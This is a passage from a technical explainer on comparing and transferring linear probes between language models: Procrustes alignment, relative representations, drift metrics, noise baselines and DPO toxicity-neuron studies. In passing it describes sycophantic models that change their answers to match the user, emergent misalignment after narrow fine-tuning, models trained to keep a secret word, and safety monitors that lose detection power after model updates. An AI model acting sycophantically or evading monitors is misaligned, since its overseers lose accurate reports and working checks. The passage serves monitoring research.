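Two models can also give different directions because the researcher ran them differently. Using the same texts may not prevent this, because the same text can become different tokens. Each of Tsatsos's base models shares a tokeniser with its successors, and Tsatsos gave them all raw text with no chat template (the markers that show a chatbot where each person's turn begins and ends). Every model in a family therefore received exactly the same tokens. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, at the same layer in each model. Without the template, the chat models ran outside the format their developers had trained them on.

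Unrelated models usually have different tokenisers, so their tokens cannot match exactly. Alpman and Altun instead gave each model its own chat template. Two of the templates contain a date, which the researchers fixed at 26 July 2024 so that it would not vary between runs.

Unrelated models may also have different numbers of layers. Probing each model at the same relative depth allows for this. Alpman and Altun probed 60% of the way through each model, then repeated the work at 50%. Their probes for detecting true statements, when transferred between models, had an AUC of 0.82 at 60% and 0.67 at 50%. A bad result at one depth is therefore poor evidence that two models represent a property differently.

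### Matching the coordinates of unrelated models

Independently trained models share no coordinates, and their activations may not even have the same number of dimensions. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment matches one model's coordinates to the other's by finding the best rotation. Alpman and Altun's version works as follows:

1. Collect some ordinary sentences to serve as anchors. These need no labels. Alpman and Altun used 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.
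2. Run the anchors through both models, save the activations, and subtract each model's average. This gives a matrix $A_0$ for the source model and $B_0$ for the target model, with one row for each sentence.
3. Find the rotation $R$ that brings the source activations as close as possible to the target activations, by minimising $\lVert A_0R^\top - B_0 \rVert^2$. A singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to factor a matrix, gives the answer directly: if $B_0^\top A_0 = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $R = UV^\top$.
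4. Multiply the source model's probe direction $w_A$ by $R$. The researcher can now measure the angle between $Rw_A$ and the target model's own probe direction, or use $Rw_A$ as a probe on the target model.

In the two-dimensional example, a few anchors would be enough to recover the 90-degree turn. Step 4 would then map $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and the cosine would rise from 0 to 1.

If the models have different widths, $R$ is rectangular, but the method is otherwise the same. A larger problem is that the centred activations from 600 sentences span at most 599 dimensions, while the full activation space has between 2,560 and 4,096. Applying $R$ removes any part of a probe direction outside that span.

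With fewer anchors than dimensions, an unrestricted linear map can usually match the two sets of activations exactly, even if the models have nothing in common. Yao and colleagues make this point using an earlier result by Kornblith and colleagues. Such a fit would be no evidence that the models are alike, which is why only rotations are allowed.

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its similarity to the anchors:

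$$r(x) = \big(\cos(h_x, h_{a_1}),\ \cos(h_x, h_{a_2}),\ \dots,\ \cos(h_x, h_{a_k})\big)$$

A vector can be described by a list of its similarities to a set of anchors. Every model uses the same anchors in the same order, so the lists can be compared directly. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's activations doesn't change the lists, but shifting the activations does. Moschella and colleagues tried this on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors trained on different data. The average cosine between the two vectors for the same word was 0.01. It rose to 0.86 when they described each word by its similarities to 300 anchor words.

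In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used angular distances instead of cosines and combined the activations from all layers. They trained probes on these distances in one language model and applied them unchanged to others. On average, the probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC. The probes predicted the correct answers to two-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with an AUC of 0.96 both within and across models. On TruthfulQA, the AUC fell from 0.89 within a model to 0.73 across models, although a probe trained on the target model could predict the answers well.

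A probe on relative representations has one weight for each anchor, so it has no direction in either model's activation space. It can show whether two models arrange toxic and harmless texts in similar ways, but measuring the angle between two probe directions requires a method like Procrustes.

As a compromise, Lee and Kondor take a collection of linear probes, discard every part of the activations that affects none of their scores, and align only what remains. With 11 probes from Qwen-2.5-7B and no labels from Mistral-7B, this gave AUCs on Mistral of 0.97 for sentiment, 0.93 for toxicity and 0.67 for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). The jailbreak probe had scored 0.97 on Qwen. In another test, they used a collection of eight probes that included none for privacy violations. A privacy-violation probe then reached an AUC of only 0.68 on Mistral through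 the restricted alignment, compared with 0.93 when they aligned the full activations. Lee and Kondor treat the drop as a useful warning that the collection does not cover the property, but it also shows that a restricted alignment can lose a direction that has a counterpart in the other model.

### How well directions carry over

Alpman and Altun's study, from November 2026, is the most thorough test of Procrustes alignment for probes. It covers six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each can serve as source or target, which gives 30 ordered pairs. For each pair they compared the transferred probe with a probe of the same kind trained on the target model, and calculated

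$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{AUC of transferred probe} - 0.5}{\text{AUC of target's own probe} - 0.5}$$

The table gives median results for the first 12 pairs, which involve only Qwen and Gemma. The shares are medians over pairs, so they don't exactly match the ratios of the AUCs shown.

| Task | Difference of means: target's own | Difference of means: transferred | Share kept | Logistic regression: transferred |
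|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or benign request (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| Unsafe or merely alarming request (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| Hard or easy maths problem (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |
| True or false statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |

On the first three tasks, where the label is a property of the request, the difference of means kept 94% to 99.5%. The 18 pairs involving Llama or OLMo kept a similar 94.4% to 99.0% on these tasks, and 86.6% on TruthfulQA. These figures are high for probes that used no labels from the target model, but a probe trained on the target model with a few labels would often do as well. It needed at most 4 labelled examples to match the transferred probe on XSTest, 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500.

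The difference of means matched or beat logistic regression on all four tasks. This is probably because logistic regression and LDA rely heavily on directions in which the activations vary little, and these directions match poorly between models. Alpman and Altun first suspected that logistic probes put too much weight outside the dimensions that the anchors span, but the data did not support this. On TruthfulQA, the strong shrinkage that worked best within one model gave a transferred AUC of 0.81, against 0.82 for the pure difference of means. With only slight shrinkage, larger training sets raised the AUC on the original model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred AUC from 0.72 to 0.62. Logistic probes did better in one case, at 0.83 against 0.78, on prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model) from a different dataset than the training examples.

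Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps, including ridge regression, which is a linear map with a penalty on large weights, and small neural networks. All reproduced the anchors' activations better than Procrustes did but transferred probes less well. With 600 anchors, the cosine between predicted and actual activations was 0.60 for Procrustes and 0.66 to 0.71 for the others. The median AUC of transferred difference-of-means probes was 0.88 for Procrustes and 0.81 to 0.85 for the others. Using 20,000 anchors did not change the ranking.

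A flexible map can fit well by matching mainly the directions that vary most in the anchors. With 20,000 anchors, the top quarter of directions by variance contained 97% of the variance. Ridge regression shrank the bottom quarter about seven times as much as the top quarter, but about 40% of the MATH-500 probe's squared length lay outside the top quarter. Procrustes cannot shrink some directions more than others, so it preserved more of the information the probes used.

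The transferred probes worked well even when their directions were far from the target model's own. On MATH-500, the probe kept about 95% of its above-chance AUC although the cosine was only about 0.13, an angle of 83 degrees. A cosine gives every direction equal weight, while AUC depends mainly on directions along which the activations vary. Small training sets and the limited span of the anchors caused some of the gap between directions, but after Alpman and Altun corrected for both, the cosine was still only 0.21 on MATH-500 and 0.63 on hh-rlhf. The models do differ, but a large angle after alignment is not enough to show that one lacks the feature.

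The choice of anchors also affects the result. Replacing the SQuAD sentences with a mixture of prose, code, conversations and text in other languages raised the AUC for prompt injections from 0.78 to 0.89, but made little difference on the four main tasks. Unlabelled anchors that resembled the test data raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.81 to 0.86 across all 30 pairs. Part of the apparent difference between the models was therefore due to anchors that varied along the wrong directions.

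In their comparison with relative representations, Alpman and Altun found a median AUC of 0.71 for Bakker and Louizos's method with logistic probes, against 0.82 for Procrustes. But Alpman and Altun used SQuAD anchors, whereas Bakker and Louizos take anchors from the task's own training data, so the comparison probably understates how well the method can work.

### When the label depends on the model

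Transfer was weaker for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. The label was whether the model changed its answer to match the user's stated view. The target model's own difference-of-means probe had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the transferred one. For logistic probes, the AUC was 0.82 for the target model's own probe and 0.62 for the transferred one.

The models gave in to the user on different prompts, so a probe that predicts one model's behaviour perfectly would make mistakes about another's, even if both models represented sycophancy along the same direction. To separate this effect from a difference in directions, Alpman and Altun left each probe on its source model and scored it against the target model's labels. This step involves no change of coordinates, so any loss must come from disagreement between the labels. They then transferred the probe and measured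 the additional loss.

On prompts where the user's view contradicted the answer that both models would otherwise have given, the average AUC of the difference-of-means probes fell from 0.913 to 0.800 when the labels changed, then to 0.798 when the probe also moved to the other model, so nearly all the loss came from the labels. On the full set of 300 prompts, label disagreement explained only 31% of the average loss. For logistic probes, the loss was split more evenly between labels and transfer on both sets. These shares are rough because the experiment covered only four models and 32 claims.

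The same confusion can arise between a model and its fine-tuned version. If training makes a chatbot less sycophantic, its labels change even if its coordinates stay the same, and the reference model's probe will appear to get worse. Scoring that probe on the reference model's activations, but against the trained model's labels, shows how much of the drop comes from the change in labels.

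## What numbers describe how a feature differs between two models?

Suppose a researcher has a toxicity probe fitted on a reference model, a trained model that shares the reference model's coordinates, and both models' activations on the same labelled texts. The researcher can measure whether the activations moved along the probe direction, whether the activations for toxic and harmless texts moved apart, whether the direction itself rotated, and whether pushing the activations along it changes the output. Training can change any one of these without changing the others.

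### Definitions

Let $\bar h_R$ and $\bar h_T$ be the average activations of the reference and trained models over the same texts, and let $\hat w$ be a fixed direction, usually the reference model's probe direction. The projection shift is the average movement along it:

$$\text{projection shift} = \hat w \cdot (\bar h_T - \bar h_R)$$

Computing the shift in projection needs no labels, and because a projection is a sum, researchers can split the shift into contributions from individual neurons. However, the shift includes any movement common to all texts, which may have nothing to do with toxicity. With labels, researchers can compute the shift for each class. The average of the two shifts is the common movement, and their difference is the change in the gap between the classes.

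The part of an activation that is common to all inputs can be very large. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, applied the same 171 emotion directions to base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 while they read 500 neutral dialogues. Each reading was the cosine between a direction and the activation, rather than the projection. For the two models with 9 billion parameters, the 171 average readings correlated at 0.999. After Hollowell subtracted each model's mean activation, the correlation was −0.12, although it stayed at 0.83 and 0.95 for the other two sizes. The near-perfect agreement at 9 billion parameters therefore came from a component that is present in every dialogue, whatever its topic. The −0.12 is itself hard to interpret, because centred activations average to zero, and their average cosine with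 a direction differs from zero only because they have different lengths.

With $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the classes' mean scores and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation within a class, the formula for separation, or d-prime, is

$$d' = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sigma}$$

A shift shared by all texts does not change the separation. Separation can grow because the means move apart or because the scores within each class become less spread out, so it helps to report $m_1 - m_0$ and $\sigma$ as well.

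AUC depends only on how a probe ranks the texts. Applying the reference model's probe unchanged to the trained model gives the AUC of the frozen probe, and fitting a new probe on the trained model gives the AUC of the refitted probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, defines the frozen probe's loss as

$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUC}(w_R \text{ on } h_T) - \text{AUC}(w_R \text{ on } h_R)$$

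with both terms computed on the same held-out texts.

The rotation angle compares the directions that one fitting method finds in the two models:

$$\theta = \arccos(\hat w_R \cdot \hat w_T)$$

It says nothing about how well either direction separates the classes.

All of these numbers describe activations. To learn whether the direction affects what the trained model does, a researcher has to intervene, for example by adding a multiple of $\hat w_R$ to the trained model's activations and measuring how its output changes.

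### How separation, AUC and angle are related

Suppose both classes' scores are Gaussian with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Take a random positive example with score $S_1$ and a random negative one with score $S_0$. Their difference is also Gaussian, with mean $m_1 - m_0$. The variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. AUC is the chance that the difference is above zero:

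$$\text{AUC} = P(S_1 - S_0 > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Near its maximum, AUC hardly responds to large changes. Raising $d'$ from 3 to 4 raises AUC only from 0.983 to 0.998.

Researchers often invert the formula to calculate $d'$ from AUC, as $d' = \sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$. An AUC of 1 would give an infinite separation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, avoids this by capping AUC at $1 - 1/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of texts in the smaller class. With 100 texts in each class, the largest possible $d'$ is 3.64, so a feature whose separation grew from 4 to 6 would appear unchanged.

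The angle is related to separation in a simple way if the classes are round, meaning that the activations vary equally in all directions within each class. Let the class means in the trained model be a distance $D$ apart, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The best probe points from one mean to the other and has a separation of $D/\sigma$. For a frozen probe at an angle $\theta$ to that line, the gap between the mean scores is only $D\cos\theta$, while the spread is still $\sigma$. Therefore

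$$\frac{d'_{\text{frozen}}}{d'_{\text{refitted}}} = \frac{D\cos\theta/\sigma}{D/\sigma} = \cos\theta$$

By the $\cos\theta$ formula, the frozen probe keeps 87% of the separation after a rotation of 30 degrees and half after 60 degrees. Tsatsos derives both formulas but presents this one only as a point of comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the direction turns towards dimensions in which the activations barely vary, the frozen probe can keep much more than $\cos\theta$ of the separation.

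### Three ways to change a feature

Take a reference model in which harmless texts have a mean score of −1 and toxic texts a mean score of +1. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the probe flags any text that scores above zero. Its separation is 2. Now suppose that training does one of three things:

- (a) The direction from harmless to toxic rotates by 30 degrees.
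- (b) Both classes move by +1 along the probe direction.
- (c) The class means move to −2 and +2.

| | Reference | (a) Rotation | (b) Common shift | (c) Doubled separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection shift, both classes together | – | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Separation, frozen probe | 2 | 1.73 | 2 | 4 |
| AUC, frozen probe | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| AUC, refitted probe | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
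| Rotation angle | – | 30° | 0° | 0° |
| Harmless texts flagged | 16% | 19% | 50% | 2% |

No single number fully describes the difference between the models. The angle detects only the rotation, and the projection shift detects only the common shift. The frozen probe's AUC falls in (a) and rises in (c), so the two effects can cancel. If training doubled the separation and also rotated the direction by 60 degrees, the frozen probe's separation would be $4\cos 60° = 2$, and its AUC would still be 0.92.

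Case (b) matters most to anyone who uses a probe as an alarm. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests, with their threshold left at zero, flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests in four base models. The same probes flagged 38–68% in the successors fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, although AUC on that test set changed by no more than 0.042. A researcher can also miss case (b) by standardising each model's activations with its own averages, as Laubrock does, because this removes the common shift before the probe is applied. This is reasonable for studying directions, but a deployed probe would keep its old averages.

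AUC can also hide losses at the strict thresholds that alarms often use. One of Duan's monitors detects high-stakes requests. Its AUC fell by a median of only 0.014 after model updates, but the share of high-stakes requests it caught while flagging 1% of other requests fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

### Comparing the frozen and refitted probes

If both probes work well, the trained model still separates the classes along the old direction. But the representation may have changed in ways that don't affect the ranking, as in case (b).

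If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the property is still decodable. Duan refitted probes in 42 cases, recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, and reasonably concludes that the signal had drifted rather than disappeared, though the new probes might be using a different cue. In Laubrock's study of whether a text was written by a person or an AI, classifiers that used only word counts did as well as the probes or better. A refitted probe could succeed on such texts as long as the trained model still encoded the words.

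The refitted probe's AUC alone is even less informative about change. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) points out that this AUC can be the same whether the representation is unchanged or has shifted but is still decodable.

When both probes fail, the property is no longer linearly decodable at that layer and position. It may be decodable elsewhere, or by a nonlinear probe. For properties of the model's own behaviour, such as sycophancy, the researcher should first check whether the labels have changed.

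A refitted probe can do worse than a frozen one when the training data are few or differ from the test data, even though the fitting procedure could have chosen the old weights. Tsatsos fitted probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model's probe had an AUC of 0.763 and the chat model's own probe had 0.735. A refitted probe's AUC is therefore only an estimate of what a linear probe could achieve.

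Both probes often get worse, by different amounts. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Their probes identified which task a prompt had assigned to a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted probe's fell to 0.792. Ravulapalli and Chadha reject the interpretation that about half of the frozen probe's drop was lost information and the other half was rotation. The LDA example with correlated noise shows one reason why. The frozen probe did worse than the refitted one in that example, although the class means had not moved.

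Rotation may also be only part of a larger change of coordinates. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The best rotation of the new activations back towards the old ones undid only about half of the drift. Undoing the rest required also stretching or shearing the space, in 16 to 64 dimensions, so no single angle could describe the whole change.

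Tsatsos summarizes the comparison by dividing the frozen probe's separation by the refitted probe's, and Laubrock uses the difference between the two. Neither number is informative when both probes are near maximum separation. On textbook summaries, Laubrock's probes at the text's own tokens reached maximum separation in 89% of model-layer combinations, so they could hardly have revealed a loss.

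### Using one model's direction on the other

An intervention needs a measure of its own. Laubrock adds a vector $\alpha \hat w$ to the activation, then subtracts the same vector instead, and takes half the difference between the results:

$$E(\hat w) = \tfrac12\big[\,y(h + \alpha\hat w) - y(h - \alpha\hat w)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the log-odds of one answer against another. Taking the difference removes any effect that a disturbance of that size has in both directions, such as making the model less certain. Laubrock uses this measure within single models. To compare two models, a researcher can compute $E(\hat w_R)$ in both with the same $\alpha$. If the effect is similar, the later layers of the trained model still respond to the reference model's direction, but this does not show that the trained model relies on that direction without the intervention.

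The two effects may also differ because one model gives more extreme answers in general. Among texts of the same class, the log-odds had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.53 in Laubrock's base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained models. The same push could look several times stronger in a post-trained model for this reason alone. Dividing each effect by that model's standard deviation makes the comparison fairer.

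Researchers can also remove a direction by replacing $h$ with $h - (\hat w \cdot h)\hat w$. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found several directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by contrasting reckless and cautious speakers, then removed them all from the activations throughout a later fine-tuning run on narrow harmful data. A judge model rated 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions as misaligned without the intervention, and 0.0% with it. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. This is strong evidence that directions from the reference model affected the result of training. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so they were not specific to the unwanted side effect.

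### Checking for noise

A researcher also needs to know how large each number would be if training had done nothing in particular to toxicity.

The baseline for angles comes from refitting the probe on resampled data. Duan fitted five probes for each model, task and layer, each on a different 85% of the training texts. Tsatsos had no such baseline for the probes' weights. The cosines between each base model's probe and the probe fitted on its distilled successor were 0.67 to 0.77, and Tsatsos treats these only as lower bounds on how well the directions agree.

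Split-half agreement can correct an angle for sampling error. The researcher divides the texts into two halves, finds a direction from each half in each model, and computes

$$\cos\theta_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos(R_1, T_2)}{\sqrt{\cos(R_1, R_2)\,\cos(T_1, T_2)}}$$

where $R_1$ is the reference model's direction from the first half, and so on. If the halves agree at 0.8 within each model and the models agree at 0.6, the corrected cosine is 0.75, and the angle falls from 53 to 41 degrees. Comparing $R_1$ with $T_2$ keeps shared sampling errors from making the models look too similar. In practice, researchers average over many random splits. When Tsatsos did this with 200 splits for differences of means, the cosines changed by less than 0.03.

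Random directions serve as a baseline for the probe direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) draws a vector of length one uniformly at random and scores texts with it the same way as with the probe. This baseline is easy to beat because activations vary very little along most directions. For interventions, Laubrock uses 100 harder baselines. Fifty are random directions within the 20 dimensions in which same-class activations vary most, and fifty are differences between the means of random halves of the same class. If a probe direction has a larger effect than all 100, the p-value is 1/101.

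A direction can change more than every random direction but no more than other meaningful directions. To test for this, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from the possible ways of dividing eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", had a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median.

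The prompts are a sample too, and the usual way to estimate the resulting uncertainty is the bootstrap. Each round draws a new set of prompts from the original set with replacement and recomputes the measure for both models. After 1,000 rounds, the reported interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Related texts have to stay together in each draw. Laubrock's 103 newspaper segments came from only 14 articles, so Laubrock resampled whole articles. Nadaf generated up to 50 answers to each question and likewise treated the question as the unit. Intervals based on cross-validation can be too narrow for a similar reason. Any two of Tsatsos's eight folds shared six of their seven groups of training prompts, so their results were not independent.

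Bootstrapping prompts does not measure how much results vary between training runs. Duan trained one of the updates with three random seeds, and the median $\Delta$AUC differed by at most 0.024 between seeds. A difference of 0.01 between two models is therefore weak evidence about a training method. Numerical error is rarely a concern by comparison. Hollowell found that running the same extraction on different hardware changed cosines only from the fourth decimal place.

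### Fixed text or each model's own text

A researcher can have both models read the same texts or let each model write its own. If both read the same texts, any difference in the activations comes from the models. Nadaf applies the same logic to one model, which reads the same response after two different descriptions of the speaker. Nadaf checks that the response tokens match exactly, so the response's content cannot explain a difference in the activations.

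With self-generated text, changed content and changed representation are mixed together. Suppose a chatbot's average toxicity score on its own replies falls from 1.0 to 0.2 after training. It may simply be writing milder replies. To find out, the researcher can have the trained model read the reference model's replies. If it scores 0.9 on those, the total change splits into two parts:

$$0.2 - 1.0 = \underbrace{(0.9 - 1.0)}_{\text{same text, different model}} + \underbrace{(0.2 - 0.9)}_{\text{same model, different text}}$$

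Here, seven eighths of the drop comes from what the chatbot writes. Self-generated text can also make separation and AUC impossible to measure, because a successfully trained chatbot may write too few toxic replies to form a class. Self-generated text is still the right choice for learning what a monitor would encounter in use. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses both designs on models trained to keep a word secret. In some conditions each model writes its own replies, and in another every model reads the same neutral replies to a request for a hint.

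One weakness of fixed text is that it may be less natural to one model than to the other. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) ran the instruction-tuned and base versions of Llama-3.1-70B on replies written by the tuned version and by four other chat models. The tuned version's next-word predictions were much more certain on its own replies than on the others, while the base version showed almost no such difference. If the fixed text comes from the reference model, part of the measured change may therefore arise because the trained model would not have written that text. Running both models on both sets of replies helps to check this. In the example, if the reference model also scores about 0.3 on the trained model's replies, the models differ by about 0.1 on either set, and the split doesn't depend on whose text the researcher starts from.

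The measured difference also depends on the topic of the fixed text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a word-guessing game moved models' activations roughly three to five times farther on prompts about the game than on neutral prompts. A researcher who uses only neutral texts could conclude that training changed very little, so the fixed set should include texts like those the model was trained on.

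## What can changes along a probe direction say about what training did?

When a trained model's activations score lower on a toxicity probe than its reference model's, training may have made the model less toxic by changing how it represents toxicity. Toxicity is a good case for testing this because researchers can separately measure how toxic the model's output is, and can change individual neurons to check whether the output changes as expected from the probe.

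### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, fitted a toxicity probe to GPT-2 Medium. They used 561,808 labelled online comments, kept a tenth for validation, and averaged the last layer's activations over the tokens of each comment. The probe classified 94% of the validation comments correctly.

They then searched the model's own weights for vectors close to the probe direction. An MLP layer adds to the residual stream through its neurons:

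$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 + m_3v_3 + \dots$$

Here $v_i$ is neuron $i$'s value vector, which is fixed, and $m_i$ is how active the neuron is on the current input. If a value vector points the same way as the probe direction, the neuron pushes the residual stream towards "toxic" whenever it is active. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 neurons with the highest cosines. Many of the top ones raise the probability of swear words and insults.

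Next they trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other answer. The loss compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the original model.

After DPO, the average toxicity of the model's responses to 1,199 provoking prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the weights had hardly changed, and the toxic neurons' value vectors still had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals. The neurons had become less active because many tiny weight changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons instead of removing them. When they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, toxicity rose back to 0.458.

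This reversal is good evidence that the trained model can still produce toxic text through those neurons, but much weaker evidence that their reduced activity caused most of the improvement, since amplifying a toxic neuron tenfold might make any model more toxic. A drop along the probe direction is also less surprising than it would be if people had written the training examples. Lee and colleagues used the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text for the non-preferred answers, so DPO trained the model against text that the probe direction had helped to produce.

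### Each neuron's share of the change

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They fitted a toxicity probe to each, with accuracies from 91% to 96%, and calculated how much each MLP neuron's contribution along the probe direction changed:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}}v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}}v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right)\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

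This is the neuron's part of the projection shift with the sign reversed, so a positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron contributes less toxicity after DPO. (One table in the paper's appendix uses the opposite sign.) The activities $m_i$ are averages over 20 generated tokens for each of the same 1,199 prompts, so milder generated text can also contribute to the change.

Suppose a neuron's value vector has a component of 0.5 along the probe direction, and its activity falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Its contribution falls from 0.20 to 0.15, so $\Delta_i = 0.05$. A second neuron has a component of −0.5 and an activity of −0.10. Its value vector points away from the probe direction, but its activity is also negative, so its contribution is +0.05 and it too adds toxicity. If its activity rises to −0.06, its contribution falls to 0.03 and $\Delta_i = 0.02$. Slightly negative activity is common in these models.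 Average activity was negative for about half of the neurons in the three larger models and for 87% of those in GPT-2.

Between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, lowered their projection onto the probe, and the rest raised it. Yang and colleagues describe DPO as balancing these opposing effects. However, one would also expect a roughly even split along a direction unrelated to the training. Across all neurons, a neuron's change in activity had almost no correlation with how closely its value vector matched the probe (0.001 to 0.004). The percentages alone are therefore weak evidence about toxicity.

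Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that lowered their projection into four groups:

| Group | Value vector points towards toxicity | Activity before DPO | Change in activity | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama | Share in Gemma | Share in Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Yes | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| TN | Yes | Negative | Falls | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
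| AP | No | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| AN | No | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

Lee and colleagues considered only the TP group. Yang and colleagues found all four groups in every model, but two yes-or-no properties will sort neurons into four groups for any direction, so this isn't a discovery about DPO. The changes in activity also follow from the definitions. The value vectors hardly change, so the projection of a neuron that points towards toxicity can fall only if the neuron's activity falls. To find out whether the groups matter, Yang and colleagues had to change them and look at the output.

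### What patching adds

In activation patching, a researcher runs one model but replaces some of its activations with values from another. Yang and colleagues ran each original model with chosen neurons set to their average activity in the DPO version. If the output becomes less toxic, the new activity of those neurons is enough to cause the drop in toxicity.

Projection cannot establish this because it measures only what a neuron adds directly along one direction. The same neuron may also affect the output through other directions or by changing what later layers do. Patching includes all these effects. The table gives the average toxicity of the output, measured with a different classifier than Lee and colleagues used.

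| | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patching the 256 neurons closest to the probe direction | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patching TP | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Patching TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Patching TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
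| Patching all four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. This is strong evidence against the idea that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons, even in GPT-2, the model for which Lee and colleagues proposed it.

Patching all four groups lowers toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral, but in Llama and Gemma it achieves only 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction, respectively. The four groups exclude every neuron whose projection rose during DPO, so the patched models should have been less toxic than the DPO models. Some of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma must therefore come from elsewhere, such as the attention layers, or from differences between prompts that are lost when patching holds each neuron at its average.

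The results are unlikely to come just from holding neurons at an average, whatever that average is. When Yang and colleagues patched the neurons whose projection had risen, toxicity went up in all four models, for example from 0.488 to 0.686 in Gemma. (The rise to 0.853 in GPT-2 is less informative, because that intervention also made the model far worse at predicting ordinary text.) So for large groups of neurons, the sign of the projection change predicted whether the output would become more or less toxic.

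Yang and colleagues also changed activations without using any information from the DPO models. They took the 55% of neurons that best matched the probe direction or its opposite, and raised or lowered the activation of each by 1%, whichever should reduce toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, matching or beating DPO in all four models. Tiny changes spread over many neurons are therefore enough to make a model much less toxic, though DPO may still work partly in other ways.

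The neuron-level results also depend on treating toxicity as one direction. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues tried three directions, which corresponded roughly to offensive swearing, milder insults and sexual language. About 74% of neurons moved towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. Wehner and Fritz found that toxicity probes fitted on different samples can be 76 degrees apart, so fitting the probe on a new sample of comments might also change which group many neurons fall into.

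### Persona vectors

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to character traits such as dishonesty. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, find a direction for a trait by prompting the model to show it and then to avoid it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes the steps for altruism:

1. Give the model the same questions under instructions to be altruistic and under instructions not to be.
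2. Have another model rate each response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and keep the pairs in which the altruistic response scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.
3. Run the responses through the model and average the activations over each response's tokens.
4. Subtract the average for the non-altruistic responses from the average for the altruistic ones.

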